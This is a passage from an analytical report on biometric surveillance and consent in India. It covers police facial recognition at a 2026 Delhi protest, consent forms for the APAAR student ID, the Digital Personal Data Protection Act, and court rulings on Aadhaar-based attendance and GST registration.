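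The police had plausible reasons for concern. They had registered ten criminal cases over the clashes, for offences including rioting and assaulting public servants, and a known offender might use a large crowd as cover. On 27 July, officials announced that the system had found 2,873 people, 989 of them linked to serious crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *101 murder accused among 989 identified in CJP protest* (2026).

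In August the police defended the search in an affidavit to the Supreme Court. They called it a proportionate way to keep order and said the system did not "capture, create, generate or maintain profiles of every individual" at the site (Roy, *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*). They also said the system held only the details of people accused of serious offences.

The claim about profiles can be true only of what the system keeps, because the software has to measure every face it scans before it can tell whether that face is in the database. Everyone who passed a working camera was therefore part of the search. The police can fairly answer that discarding a stranger's template within a second is less intrusive than storing it, but outsiders have no way to confirm that the police do this.

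The affidavit's figures also make the claim about serious offences hard to assess. In the breakdown by offence that Patrika reproduces, the named categories, which include murder, robbery, kidnapping and drug offences, add up to 989 people. The remaining 1,884, almost two thirds, appear under "other" offences, which might be grave or minor. Civilsdaily notes that the affidavit does not say whether those flagged were convicts, accused or merely named in a case. Of the matches, 2,402 came from Crime Kundli, the force's own biometric database, and 471 from other police dossiers.

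Carnegie Endowment (2020) observed that officials dismiss privacy fears by saying the technology is aimed only at criminals. That gives a protester without a police record some reassurance about being arrested, but less about being watched. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) quotes a 19-year-old student who regularly attended protests as saying, "I always felt watched." The student said police at metro stations recognised people from footage by their bags or masks, which requires no face database.

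### Flagged at a protest while in prison

In September The Indian Express compared some of the 2,873 names with police, jail and court records. According to Patrika's account of the Express report, at least 25 of the 205 people checked were in prison when the system placed them at Jantar Mantar. Seventeen of the 25 were accused of murder, four of attempted murder and four of sexual offences. Police had arrested one of the prisoners over the killing of a gym owner in south Delhi.

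The 205 were not a random sample. The newspaper picked people facing the gravest charges:

| Charge | Flagged by police | Examined |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 101 | 101 |
| Rape | 61 | 61 |
| Child sexual offences | 6 | 6 |
| Attempted murder | 62 | 37 |

People accused of murder are much more likely to be in custody than people accused of petty theft, so the share of the 205 who were in prison (25, or 12 percent) can't be assumed to hold for all 2,873.

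There could still be more than 25 false matches among the 205, because the check could catch a mistake only when the wrongly named person was in custody. If half the people in these categories of the database were in custody, and false matches fell on records at random, 25 false matches to prisoners would imply about 25 more to people who were free. About a quarter of the 205 flags would then be wrong.

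Faulty paperwork might explain some cases. A prisoner could have been out on temporary bail that was missing from the records, or an officer could have filed a photograph under the wrong name, so that the software matched the face correctly but gave police the wrong identity. Oddly, 21 of the 25 flags came on 25 July. A camera or setting might have gone wrong that day, or the system might have scanned many more people. Daily totals would help settle this, but the police have not released them.

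The police reply that a match only starts an inquiry. Brut's *How Delhi Police Identified 2,873 People Using Facial Recognition At CJP Protest* reports their statement that officers would act only after "field verification" to establish whether a person had really been at the site. This is the right principle, and an officer who asked where these 25 people were should quickly have discovered the mistake.

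But the police had already used the unverified total twice, first in public and then in court. Announcing that 101 people accused of murder had attended a protest can discredit the protest even if officers never question any of them. Officers could easily have checked the names against prison rolls without visiting anyone's home. The police have not published what counts as verification, who does it or how long it may take.

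### What the courts have done about Jantar Mantar

On 1 September 2026 the Supreme Court ended the criminal cases arising from the student protests of 20 to 25 July. The central government and four states had asked for this, according to The Hitavada's *SC quashes all FIRs against CJP protesters; Sept 5 march called off* (2026), and the court extended the order to the whole country. It used its constitutional power to do "complete justice" and cited the young protesters' futures.

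Outlook India's *Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026) reports that the order excluded the 2,873 people whom the software had flagged and let the government proceed against them. The grounds for doing so are not obvious, since neither having an old police record nor attending a protest is a new offence. People on the list may also lose a protection that other marchers received, because of matches that the police say they still have to verify.

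The police have suggested a narrower use. According to Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch 'criminals'*, they said in their affidavit that a special investigation team would examine only people with records of serious crimes, such as murder, attempted murder, gang robbery, rape and sexual offences against children. Those categories cover 514 of the 2,873, if all the robbery cases count.

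The court has not decided whether the search itself was lawful. On 13 August it agreed to hear a petition by A.A. Rahim, a member of the upper house, who is challenging face recognition at protests and asking what legal basis the police have for collecting the data. It does not appear to have ruled on the petition.

Aishe Ghosh, a former student union president, filed a separate petition in the Delhi High Court over the filming of protesters. According to The News Minute, the petition alleges that police recorded people from a permanent tower while they ate, rested and sought medical help, and that police threatened to send pictures of students to their parents and colleges. The government's lawyer replied that police routinely record protests at Jantar Mantar and that protesters film each other, and called the case "luxury litigation". The judges asked whether any written procedure governs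 policing at protest sites. This petition also appears to be undecided.

It is fair to compare ordinary police filming with protesters filming on their own phones. But with a database, police can also put names to thousands of strangers, which a bystander cannot do with a video alone.

### Telangana and the national system

The first court challenge to police face recognition in India probably came from Hyderabad, the capital of the southern state of Telangana. In May 2021 officers enforcing the Covid lockdown stopped S.Q. Masood, a social activist, and told him to take off his mask. He refused, and they photographed him anyway. Masood did not know what would happen to the picture, and the police commissioner did not answer the legal notice he sent.

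Masood petitioned the Telangana High Court, arguing that no law authorised the state's use of face recognition and that the use failed the proportionality test. The court asked the state to respond in January 2022, but almost five years later it does not appear to have ruled.

Telangana also offers some of the best evidence that face recognition can help find missing children. In 2020 its police used a tool called Darpan to trace an autistic boy who had been missing from Uttar Pradesh for five years. The tool matched his photograph with that of a child in a children's home in Assam. A correct match can bring a child home, and a false one does little harm if staff check it before telling a family. A government could keep using such a tool to find children without connecting it to cameras at protests.

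The National Crime Records Bureau, a central agency that keeps police data, has been planning a National Automated Facial Recognition System since 2019, when it first invited bids. The system would let officers in one state search photographs from another. The bureau revised the plan in 2020 to say that the system would not connect to CCTV cameras, and the government later told Parliament that the system would use only police records. Those limits are useful, but they are statements of policy, and Delhi's experience shows how a police force can expand its use of software it already has. The government does not appear to have announced that the national system is fully operational.

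### The 2022 identification law

The strongest legal support for these databases is the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act 2022, in force since 4 August that year. It replaced a 1920 law that covered only photographs, fingerprints and footprints. Police may now also take iris and retina scans, biological samples and records of behaviour such as handwriting. The government argued that investigators needed modern methods and that better evidence would lead to more convictions.

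The Act applies to anyone convicted of or arrested for any offence, although some may refuse to give biological samples. A magistrate can order other people to give measurements to help an investigation. The National Crime Records Bureau may keep the records for 75 years. It must delete the records of anyone with no earlier conviction who is released without trial, discharged or finally acquitted, unless a court orders otherwise. Because the legal system is slow, a final acquittal can come decades after the arrest.

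The police relied on this kind of authority at Jantar Mantar when they told the Supreme Court that the bureau holds offenders' biometrics under statutory provisions. The Act gives them a sound basis for keeping an arrested person's photograph. But it has no specific provision for scanning a crowd for people who resemble that photograph, and it does not let police take measurements from most of the people in the crowd. Police can point to their general duty to prevent crime and to the broad exemptions for state agencies in India's data protection law, but neither sets rules for live face searches.

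BOOM reports that police at the protest fingerprinted people without arresting or charging them, which the Act would not obviously cover either. The police would need some other legal power unless a magistrate had ordered the fingerprinting or the people fell into another category the Act lists, such as people held in preventive detention. A lawyer challenged the Act in the Delhi High Court in 2022, and that case, too, appears to be pending while the law remains in force.

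## Do Indian consent forms and data protection law allow a real refusal?

Police use facial recognition on crowds without asking permission. Most other Indian biometric systems use a form, tick box or screen to record people's agreement, but many of these include no way to decline.

### How officials collect consent

The Aadhaar enrolment form gained a tick box for consent around October 2015, when the Supreme Court was repeating in interim orders that the number was voluntary. In an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kashyap describes how consent then became routine paperwork. In 2016 the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's retail payment networks, told banks they had to get customers' consent to link Aadhaar to their accounts. A 2017 circular stressed that this consent should be "explicit".

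Officials held "consent camps" for workers in the rural jobs scheme. In March 2016 the rural development ministry asked states to bring workers to bank branches, explain the advantages of Aadhaar linking and take their consent. The camps were useful because workers could get help with the form at the branch. But in January 2017 the government made Aadhaar a condition of the scheme. Two months later the ministry complained that many consent forms were missing and set out a procedure for collecting them. In its circular for 2020–21, the ministry repeated the procedure and required every active worker's Aadhaar number to be in the database, a requirement officials could not meet if anyone refused.

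Sometimes another person or company handles the consent. In 2017 phone companies treated a customer's failure to reply within three daylight hours as consent, and some air passengers say airport staff enrolled them in Digi Yatra without asking. Huynh (2025), in *Public Infrastructure and Private Surveillance in India’s Aadhaar System*, imagines a student who opens a bank account with a face check and accepts whatever terms the bank presents. HyperVerge supplies the face-check software, and its privacy policy lets it use people's information to train its models. It relies on its clients to obtain consent for this, so the student may agree without learning that HyperVerge exists. The student's consent is not informed, even though nobody applied pressure.

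### A student number with no box for "no"

The Ministry of Education introduced the Automated Permanent Academic Account Registry (APAAR) in July 2023. It gives each student a lifelong 12-digit number linked to Aadhaar. Schools and colleges store the student's exam results, credits and other achievements under this number. The ministry hopes this will make it easier for students to change schools, move between states and transfer credits between institutions. Families that move often for work could benefit from records that do not depend on a paper certificate.

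APAAR is officially voluntary. On 11 October 2023 the ministry told states to obtain parents' consent and supplied a model form. *Rohit Anand Das vs State Of Odisha* (Mishra, 2025) quotes its terms. Parents agreed that the ministry could share the number for "limited purposes" announced from time to time. They also accepted that their child's name, address, date of birth, gender and photograph might go to scholarship bodies, educational institutions and recruitment agencies. Parents could withdraw consent later, but the form had no option to refuse it. Their consent also could not be specific, because the ministry had yet to announce some of the purposes.

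Training slides from NCERT, the central government's school curriculum body, describe how schools should collect the forms. The school calls a large parents' meeting, explains the benefits and long-term uses of APAAR, and takes questions. Parents give their consent on paper "in presence of school administration". They can raise doubts at the meeting, but a parent who wants to decline has to do so in front of the people who teach and grade their child.

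Officials also set targets. In December 2024 the school education authority in the eastern state of Odisha ordered districts to hold special Aadhaar camps and reach 100 percent Aadhaar coverage, so that every student could get an APAAR number.

Odisha's target was based on how many numbers were issued, rather than how many parents replied. Suppose a school has 500 pupils, and the parents of 480 agree, the parents of 15 refuse and the other five do not reply. Under a target like Odisha's, the school is at 96 percent and the head teacher has 15 refusals to overturn. If the district measured replies instead, the school would be at 99 percent and only the five missing replies would need attention.

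### The exam board's rule

The pressure was greatest where exams were involved. The Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE) runs national school-leaving exams, and only students on the lists that schools send it may sit them. On 27 August 2025, it announced that these lists must include APAAR numbers, according to *CBSE Class 10, 12 Exam 2026* (Shukla, 2025). Within a week, a student in Karnataka described friends who had not linked their Aadhaar and fears that exam forms would "get stuck" (Shivani, 2025, *‘Some don’t even have Aadhaar’*).

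The rule was also legally doubtful. In 2018 the Supreme Court had held that CBSE could not require Aadhaar for exams, as Business Standard reported at the time. Nobody can get an APAAR number without Aadhaar, so requiring an APAAR number also meant requiring Aadhaar.

CBSE softened the rule on 9 September, after schools complained of mismatched records, delayed corrections and parents who would not consent. Under the new procedure, described in *CBSE eases APAAR ID mandate for board exams 2026* (Kaushik, 2025), schools kept a copy of any parental refusal and entered "refused" in place of the number. If the number was missing for another reason, they entered "NOGEN", for "not generated". The board thus accepted exam candidates without an APAAR number less than two weeks after its announcement, but families who had rushed to enrol in the meantime had already handed over their details.

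### The ruling in Odisha

In December 2024, a private school in Bhubaneswar asked Rohit Anand Das, whose daughter was in kindergarten there, for a signed APAAR form and a copy of an Aadhaar card by 10 January. Das refused in writing, pointing out that the form gave no way to refuse. When the school did not answer, he went to the Orissa High Court. He wanted an opt-out on the form, tighter limits on outside access and deletion of a student's data on request, but he did not oppose APAAR itself.

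The education ministry replied that the form was clearly voluntary, that schools could record "Yes" or "No" in the national school database, and that parents could withdraw at any time. It also promised not to disclose data to third parties, which seems to conflict with a form that lists recruitment agencies. The school said it was following government instructions and had no power to decide.

Justice Sashikanta Mishra ruled for the family on 12 December 2025. He reasoned that the right to withdraw consent was not enough, because a parent can use it only after handing over the data. Since every authority agreed that the scheme was voluntary, he saw no reason why the form should not give parents the choice.

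His order was weaker than his reasoning. In paragraph 19 he directed the authorities to "consider" adding an option to refuse and to decide within two months. He did not order the deletion right or the limits on outside access that Das had requested.

### What the Supreme Court ordered, and what it left alone

Parents of CBSE pupils took a broader challenge to the Supreme Court in 2026. Their lawyer, Indira Jaising, said the ministry's form still had no option to decline, five months after the Odisha deadline. She also said that schools were threatening to deny admission and exam registration, and that some had told parents the school could lose recognition or state funding if it missed its enrolment targets. The judges recorded these allegations but made no finding on them.

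On 20 July 2026, three judges of the Supreme Court of India called an option to withhold consent "essential" in *Abhishek Baxi & Ors. versus Union of India & Ors* (2026) and applied paragraph 19 of the Odisha judgment to the whole country. The central government had accepted that judgment without appealing, according to Hindustan Times' *SC to direct CBSE to adopt Orissa HC’s opt-out safeguard* (2026).

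Paragraph 19 requires the authorities only to consider amending the form, although the legal publisher SCC Online summarises the order as a direction to amend it. An official who considered the change and rejected it would have trouble defending that decision, because the judges called the option essential. But the order includes no penalty and no system for checking compliance.

The judges closed the case without deciding several questions that the parents had raised:

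- whether APAAR is constitutional, and whether the state may require Aadhaar for it
- whether CBSE's circulars were lawful
- what should happen to a school that threatens parents
- how long the registry may keep a child's record
- what should happen to families who had already signed the old form

Jain (2026) reports in *Will Ask CBSE To Give Opt-Out Option In APAAR Consent Forms* that the court said at the hearing it would ask CBSE to address the parents' privacy concerns. The written order, however, is directed to "concerned authorities" in general. It also does not settle who decides how long a school keeps a child's disciplinary record, a question Sarathkumar (2026) raises in *APAAR Opt-Out Mandate And DPDP Act*.

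The result was narrow partly because the judges ruled without hearing the government or CBSE, though they let both come back for clarification. A court should be slow to strike down a national scheme after hearing only one side, but the judges could have called for a reply and kept the case open.

The ministry does not appear to have published a revised model form, but the exam board's practice has visibly changed. In September, CBSE described the APAAR number as completely optional on its lists for the 2027 exams, according to Free Press Journal's *CBSE Board Exams 2027* (2026). For a 17-year-old, this probably matters more than a new tick box, since exclusion from the exam was the most serious threat. The newspaper describes the option as belonging to the school, so it is less clear whether a parent could stop a school from entering an existing number.

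### What the data protection law counts as consent

The Supreme Court dismissed as "misconceived" the fear that APAAR data would be misused, because the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (DPDP Act) would govern the data. Whether the Act can prevent misuse depends on what it requires of the state and when.

Section 6 of the Act sets a high standard for consent, which must be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous". The person must give it through a clear affirmative action, so silence does not count as agreement. Consent covers only the data needed for the stated purpose. In the Act's example, a user of a telemedicine app agrees to share their phone's contact list, but the consent does not cover the list because the app does not need it to provide medical advice. By the same reasoning, a bank customer's consent to a face check would not let a supplier train software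 on the image, unless the bank had presented training as a separate purpose and the customer had agreed to it.

People must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. In a dispute, the organisation must prove that it gave proper notice and obtained consent. The notice must identify the data and the purpose, and explain how to withdraw consent and how to complain. Section 5 does not expressly require the notice to state how long the organisation will keep the data. The lack of this information was one of the parents' complaints about the APAAR form.

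But section 6 does not guarantee the service to someone who declines. The person who withdraws consent bears the consequences, and in another of the Act's examples an online shop may stop taking orders from a customer who does so. This rule makes sense for a shop that cannot deliver without an address, but it is much less help to someone whose school or ration shop asks for more data than it needs. That person would have to argue that the demand was unnecessary while going without the service.

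The Act also lets an organisation that obtained consent before the law takes effect keep using the data until the person withdraws that consent, though it must send them a notice as soon as it reasonably can. Children whose parents signed an APAAR form with no option to refuse would therefore stay enrolled unless their parents withdrew consent.

### Benefits without fresh consent

Section 7 of the DPDP Act, which is separate from section 7 of the Aadhaar Act, lists uses that need no new consent. One covers subsidies, benefits, services, certificates, licences and permits from the state. The state may process a person's data to provide any of these in either of two situations:

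1. The person has already agreed to the state's use of their data for some other benefit.
2. The data is already in a government database or register that the central government has listed for this purpose.

The Act gives the example of a pregnant woman who signs up for a maternity benefit. The government may then use her data to work out whether she qualifies for other benefits. This could help her a lot, because many poor people miss out on schemes they have never heard of, and filling in a new form for each one takes time. It also means the government can rely on one signature, which she may have given because she needed food, for later uses she did not know about.

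The government's DPDP Rules, published in November 2025, require departments doing this kind of processing to use only necessary data, keep it secure, limit how long they hold it and give people a contact for questions. The Rules apply to benefits provided under a statute, under a policy or with public money, so a ministry can rely on section 7 for a scheme that Parliament never debated.

Processing a child's data normally requires a parent's verifiable consent, but the Rules lift that requirement when the state provides a benefit or service in the child's interests. The education ministry could later argue that APAAR is such a service. The July order would be an obstacle for now, as would the Aadhaar Act, which separately requires a parent's consent to authenticate a child.

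### Exemptions for the state

Under section 17, the central government can exempt any state agency from the whole Act by notification, on grounds including national security and public order. The section does not require the exemption to be necessary or proportionate, but a court could still test it against the constitutional right to privacy.

A second exemption covers processing to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute offences. Police need it to compare a suspect's fingerprints without permission, but it is not limited to suspects, so they could also claim it for a face search of everyone at a protest. They would still have to keep the data secure, but would not need to get consent or answer requests for access and correction.

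A third exemption means that state bodies, including ordinary departments, do not have to erase data when its purpose ends or when the person asks. A parent who withdrew a child from APAAR could expect the authorities to stop using the record, but could not use the Act to have it deleted. Das had asked the Orissa High Court for this right to deletion.

### Which duties are in force

Most of the Act has not started. The government published this timetable with the Rules:

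| Start | What begins |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Definitions, the Data Protection Board that will hear complaints, and a change to the Right to Information Act |
| November 2026 | Registration of "consent managers", companies through which people can give, review and withdraw consent |
| May 2027 | Standards for consent and notice, rights of access and correction, security duties, protection for children, exemptions and most penalties |

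Under this timetable, nobody can yet rely on section 6 to challenge a form. Das's lawyer acknowledged this in 2025 and argued only that APAAR violated the section's principles. Seven months later, the Supreme Court said the Act would strictly govern APAAR but did not mention the timetable. The order can be read as imposing the Act's duties on APAAR early, which a court can do. If the authorities instead read it as a reminder of duties that begin in May 2027, students have little protection under the Act until then.

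Older rules, in force since 2011, require companies that collect biometrics and other sensitive data to give people the option of not providing it, although the companies may then withhold the service. These rules do not bind government departments.

The first substantive change to take effect made it easier for officials to withhold information. Public bodies can now refuse a Right to Information request simply because it concerns personal information, unless they decide the public interest in disclosure is greater. Journalists and transparency campaigners challenged this change in the Supreme Court in early 2026, and the case appears to be pending.

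### Is consent the wrong safeguard?

Kashyap argues that consent loses its meaning when the state builds and runs the system and controls what people need. The essay draws on Meg Leta Jones and Elizabeth Edenberg, who describe how consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, but only if the person had a viable alternative. A labourer has no other rural jobs scheme to choose, whereas a customer who dislikes one bank's terms can try another bank. On this view, the consent form itself does some harm, because officials can point to the signature instead of explaining why they need the data.

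European data protection law takes a similar position. Its preamble states that consent is unlikely to be freely given where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly when a public authority is asking. European public authorities therefore usually have to show that a law gives them a task and that the data is necessary for it.

The case for keeping a right to refuse is that it changes how officials behave. CBSE created its "refused" entry before any court had ruled on APAAR, partly because parents would not sign. The board then had to process candidates without an APAAR number, and the "NOGEN" entry let it do the same for students whose records had failed for technical reasons. Recorded refusals can also be counted, whereas the published figures on face recognition in the nutrition programme do not separate women who declined from women whose faces did not match.

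CBSE gave several reasons for its retreat, so we cannot tell how much the refusals contributed. The parents also had unusual leverage, since the board could hardly bar large numbers of students from an exam, and some families could afford to go to court. A worker who refuses consent at a consent camp may lose wages that month, and few people can hold out long enough to change a ministry's policy.

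In the APAAR cases, recognising a right to refuse took the place of requiring the state to justify the system, although a government could accept both. Because every authority called the scheme voluntary, Mishra found it unnecessary to examine the government's instructions. The Supreme Court then ordered a better consent process without applying the proportionality test that the parents had asked for. If a school now turns away a child without an APAAR number, the family can cite the July order, but may have to bring a new case to find out whether the state needed the number.

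## When have courts stopped biometric requirements, and when have they extended them?

Since the Supreme Court's 2018 judgment, Indian judges have suspended some Aadhaar and biometric requirements and allowed others. In September 2026, the Delhi High Court imposed one itself. The 2018 judgment bound all of these judges, but it settled only some uses of Aadhaar, and lower courts have differed over how closely to examine the rest.

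### School places in Delhi

Private schools in Delhi reserve some places for children who are poor, disadvantaged or have special needs, and the city government fills these places through a computerised lottery. In circulars issued in July 2022 and February 2023, the government required applicants to have an Aadhaar number. A five-year-old without a number could not enter the lottery, so the child's father petitioned the Delhi High Court. A single judge suspended the requirement in July 2023.

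The government appealed, arguing that the number would expose duplicate applications and false identities. This was a reasonable aim, since a parent who enters one child several times reduces every other child's chance of a place. The government also said it did not consult the Aadhaar database and therefore put nobody's privacy at risk.

On 13 September 2023, in *Govt of NCT of Delhi v. Sashank Yadav*, two judges of the Delhi High Court dismissed an appeal from a single judge's decision. They found the single judge's view "completely in consonance" with the Supreme Court's 2018 majority ruling that section 7 of the Aadhaar Act does not cover school admission. They did not weigh fraud against privacy because that ruling had already decided the question.

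The order was interim, so it suspended the condition but did not strike it down. Delhi had introduced the condition less than four years after the Supreme Court barred it in 2018, which shows that the ruling had done little to change officials' habits.

### Prosecutors who move between courts

The Delhi government introduced biometric attendance for its departments in April 2026, including the office that employs public prosecutors, the lawyers who present criminal cases for the state. Their association objected that a scanner in one building is poorly suited to prosecutors, who work in different courts and visit police stations. It added that court records already show their attendance. In July officials told them to register for the Aadhaar Enabled Biometric Attendance System anyway.

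The association asked the Delhi High Court to quash the biometric attendance requirement or replace it with a system designed around the courts. Justice Swarana Kanta Sharma did neither, and instead told the government to treat the petition as a complaint, hear the association in person and decide within four weeks (Prasad, 2026, *Delhi High Court Directs State To Decide Representation Objecting To Biometric Attendance*).

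On 5 October the government ordered prosecutors to mark daily attendance through Aadhaar. The association returned to court, and within days Justice Amit Mahajan suspended the order. According to Outlook India's *Delhi HC Stays Delhi Govt Order On Aadhaar Attendance For Prosecutors* (2026), the new petition raised objections about privacy, arbitrariness and the effect on courtroom work. The court has not made a final ruling on these objections, and the next hearing is due in December.

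Bar & Bench reports that the same court had earlier issued a similar order after two professors sued, suspending biometric attendance for the faculty of Jawaharlal Nehru University, which had adopted it in 2018.

### Twins without a working number

Rohit and Rahul Nikalje, twin brothers from Pune, received Aadhaar numbers as children in 2012. When they tried to update their biometrics ten years later, UIDAI rejected the update because the new ones did not match the old. Their lawyer suggested that someone might have swapped the brothers' records or captured them wrongly at enrolment.

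UIDAI then gave them a series of contradictory instructions:

1. In April 2024 its Mumbai office advised them to cancel their numbers and enrol again, and they signed the forms.
2. In May it told them that a new circular had ended that procedure and that they should correct the existing records instead.
3. They agreed, and on visits in June and September staff said the matter was in process.
4. Later they learned that UIDAI had suspended or cancelled the numbers and that they would have to enrol again after all.

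By then they were 19. Their college admissions were provisional, and Rahul, who competes in horse riding, said he could not get insurance without a valid number.

In *Rohit Bandu Nikalje v. The Regional Officer, UIDAI*, two Bombay High Court judges ruled on 6 May 2026 that the law "does not support an indefinite administrative limbo". They refused to make UIDAI restore the brothers' old Aadhaar numbers because a database with mixed-up biometrics is unreliable for everyone. They gave the brothers 15 days to apply again and UIDAI four weeks to decide, and barred UIDAI from rejecting the new applications merely because of the earlier mismatch.

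The judges said they were increasingly seeing such cases, often involving students, old people and labourers, and issued eight directions for the future. UIDAI must tell people in writing what is wrong with their record and how to fix it, must not demand documents the law does not require, and must give people enrolled as children a chance to record their biometrics again. In October 2025, the Madras High Court had similarly called correcting an Aadhaar record a fundamental right, according to Bar & Bench's *Aadhaar*.

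These directions could save people months of travelling between offices, but some are weak. UIDAI must "endeavour" to process corrections, "preferably" within four weeks, and the judges set no penalty for missing that target.

The court also did not ask why a college or an insurer should need the number. The brothers had not asked it to, and they had sued UIDAI and the state government rather than the bodies demanding Aadhaar. The judges said that the state has a legitimate interest in ensuring that every eligible resident has a working Aadhaar identity. The ruling therefore helps people who want Aadhaar and cannot get it to work, but it does not help people who would rather use another document.

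### A dispute that outlived the objection

In July 2013 a government accounts office in the state of Odisha issued circulars introducing biometric attendance. Employees challenged them, and in 2014 the state's High Court quashed the circulars because the office had not consulted staff and had not followed a manual on office administration.

The Supreme Court of India decided the government's appeal in *Union of India v. Dillip Kumar Rout* on 29 October 2025. By then the employees' lawyer accepted that they no longer opposed the system, so the two judges found that no dispute remained and let the office go ahead. They added that failing to consult employees does not by itself make a system illegal if it benefits everyone involved.

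The result is hard to fault on these facts, since no one still objected. But the four-page order does not mention privacy, Aadhaar or proportionality, so it is weak authority for imposing biometric attendance on people who object.

### The Patna judgment

Less than three months later, the Patna High Court used the Rout order in that way. Eight doctors who taught at government medical colleges in Bihar had challenged a public notice from the National Medical Commission, which regulates medical education. The notice required teachers to mark attendance by Aadhaar face authentication from 1 May 2025. They had to install an app on their own phones and use it within 100 metres of a location the college chose.

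The commission told the court that it had introduced biometric attendance in 2020, adopted the Aadhaar system in 2022, made it mandatory in August 2023, and moved towards face-based attendance that November because fingerprints had shortcomings. It pointed out that the doctors had not challenged the 2020 rule.

Bihar's advocate general, the state's chief lawyer, argued that location tracking was needed because a doctor working in Chandigarh, far across northern India, could otherwise mark himself present in Patna with an iris scan. This practical argument is strong, because the face check links the doctor to the phone and the location check links the phone to the college, so an absent doctor could get round either check alone. He also alleged that the doctors objected only once location tracking stopped them from running private practices during government hours.

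The doctors made four main points:

- Marking attendance is not a subsidy, benefit or service, so section 7 does not cover it.
- The notice had no law behind it, like the SIM card requirement that the Supreme Court had struck down.
- The 2020 rules allow authentication for good governance, but only "on a voluntary basis".
- Tracking their location and making them install an outside app invaded their privacy.

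On 17 January 2026, Justice Bibek Chaudhuri of the Patna High Court dismissed the petition in *Dr. Shyam Kumar Satyapal v. The National Medical Commission*. His judgment quotes the voluntary rule in full (paragraph 10) and describes a March 2025 ministry circular on how organisations can apply to use Aadhaar authentication, again "on voluntary basis" (paragraph 29). He concludes that the rule shows the government's intention to use Aadhaar attendance for good governance (paragraph 30). He then faults the doctors for calling authentication voluntary without naming another system that could ensure attendance.

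This reasoning wrongly expects a doctor who declines authentication to design the replacement. If authentication is voluntary, the body that wants to use it has to provide an alternative. Chaudhuri also did not compare the requirement with any less restrictive measures, although the proportionality test requires this. A college could use a fixed scanner that keeps its own records, or a register that a department head countersigns. Both might be too easy to cheat, but a court cannot know that without examining them. Chaudhuri did have some precedent, since the 2018 majority had also faulted petitioners for failing to suggest an alternative to Aadhaar.

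The other authorities cited in the judgment support it less than their number suggests. Chaudhuri quoted the Supreme Court's sentence about consultation from the Rout case but left out the employees' concession, even though the doctors in his own case plainly objected. He also cited a 2021 case about people who impersonate sureties, the guarantors for defendants on bail. In the passage he quoted, the Supreme Court only asked the government and UIDAI whether sureties could be checked.

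In *R. Annal v. The State of Tamil Nadu*, a teacher challenged Aadhaar attendance in the Madras High Court on privacy grounds. The judge replied that taxpayers fund teachers' salaries and that a teacher who would not disclose her identity could leave the service. By that standard, almost any condition of public employment would count as voluntary.

On privacy, Chaudhuri held that an "unfounded apprehension" about the data could not justify the court's intervention. The doctors had given him little evidence of, for example, what the app collected or who could see it. But under the 2017 privacy ruling, the state has to justify a limit on privacy even if nobody leaks or misuses the data. Chaudhuri did not require that justification because the doctors had not shown misuse.

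The result may still be defensible. An employer has good reason to check that staff are at work, patients suffer when doctors are absent, and the commission is a statutory body that cited rule-making powers under its own Act. The Aadhaar Act permits mandatory authentication where a law made by Parliament requires it. The central legal question was therefore whether the commission's Act required it, and the court did not answer that in its judgment.

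After dismissing the case, Chaudhuri wrote that recording attendance would not repair Bihar's health service, which needed more doctors. He added that staff forced to work for 24, 48 or 72 hours without a break would keep finding ways to fake attendance. He told the commission to have state governments start filling vacancies, preferably within six months. These remarks are relevant to whether the measure suited its purpose, which is part of the test for upholding it, but they did not affect the result.

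### Biometrics for every tax registration

Businesses register for India's goods and services tax (GST) to charge it and claim credits. Fraudsters register fake firms in other people's names and issue invoices for sales that never happened. A woman named Neha told the Delhi High Court that someone had used her PAN and Aadhaar details to obtain two GST registrations. She lost more than Rs 44.6 million from her savings account, and her bank said it had acted on what appeared to be a GST notice. She complained to the tax authorities in March 2026 and sued when they took no action.

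On 1 September the Delhi High Court gave officials a last opportunity to find a solution (Srivastava, 2026, *GST has created more problems than solving*). A week later it barred tax officials nationwide from registering anyone for GST who has not passed a biometric Aadhaar check (Srivastava, 2026, *Delhi High Court makes biometric Aadhaar authentication mandatory for GST registrations*). Until then, officials had asked for biometrics only when software marked an application as risky.

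The judges relied on figures that a minister had given Parliament:

| Year | Fraudulent registrations detected | Tax evaded | Average per registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 2,800 | Rs 151 billion | Rs 54 million |
| 2024–25 | 1,654 | Rs 131 billion | Rs 79 million |

The averages are calculated from the totals. Detected registrations fell by 41 percent, but the tax evaded fell by only 13 percent. The fall could mean targeted checks were deterring fraud, or that investigators were catching less of it.

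These losses are large, and biometrics work better against this kind of fraud than against a dealer who gives short weight. A thief who has Neha's documents does not have her fingerprints, so the check would protect her as well as the treasury. A business owner also usually needs to pass it only once, rather than every month. The check would not stop someone who lends his identity to a fraudster for a fee and turns up to be scanned.

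The figures also don't show how many of the 2,800 fake firms had skipped a biometric check, for instance because they counted as low-risk. Extending the check could have stopped only those firms. If 2,000 had already passed it, the extension could have stopped at most 800. The order's main sentence makes no exception for honest traders with worn fingerprints, although officials may tell the court about practical difficulties.

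The court was partly holding the government to its own promise of universal checks. The judges noted that the minister had told Parliament that biometric authentication would become mandatory, and that more than a year later officials had not fully carried this out. The order is interim, and ThePrint's *Delhi HC bars GST registration without biometric-based Aadhaar authentication* (2026) reports that the judges listed another hearing for 22 September. They do not appear to have lifted the order since.

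Ten months earlier the Supreme Court had refused to do the same thing when Rudra Vikram Singh, a lawyer, asked it to order Aadhaar linking and face verification for GST registrations. The government objected that stricter rules would hurt small firms and start-ups, especially in remote places with poor internet access. On 3 November 2025 the judges held that it was for the government and Parliament to balance preventing fraud against making business easy, according to *SC declines to Intervene in Public Interest Litigation Seeking Stricter GST Registration*, a summary by the tax consultancy A2Z Taxcorp. They told Singh to take his proposals to the government.

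That refusal probably left the High Court free to act, because the Supreme Court had declined to decide the policy question. The facts also differed, since Singh wanted a general reform and Neha had lost her savings. The judges were responding to a serious harm that officials had failed to prevent, as in the Sadhan Haldar case, where the same High Court ordered face recognition to trace missing children. The government's November concern about small traders still applied, but ThePrint reports that the High Court found the authorities had failed to show any difficulty in checking everyone.

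### When Aadhaar is only one option

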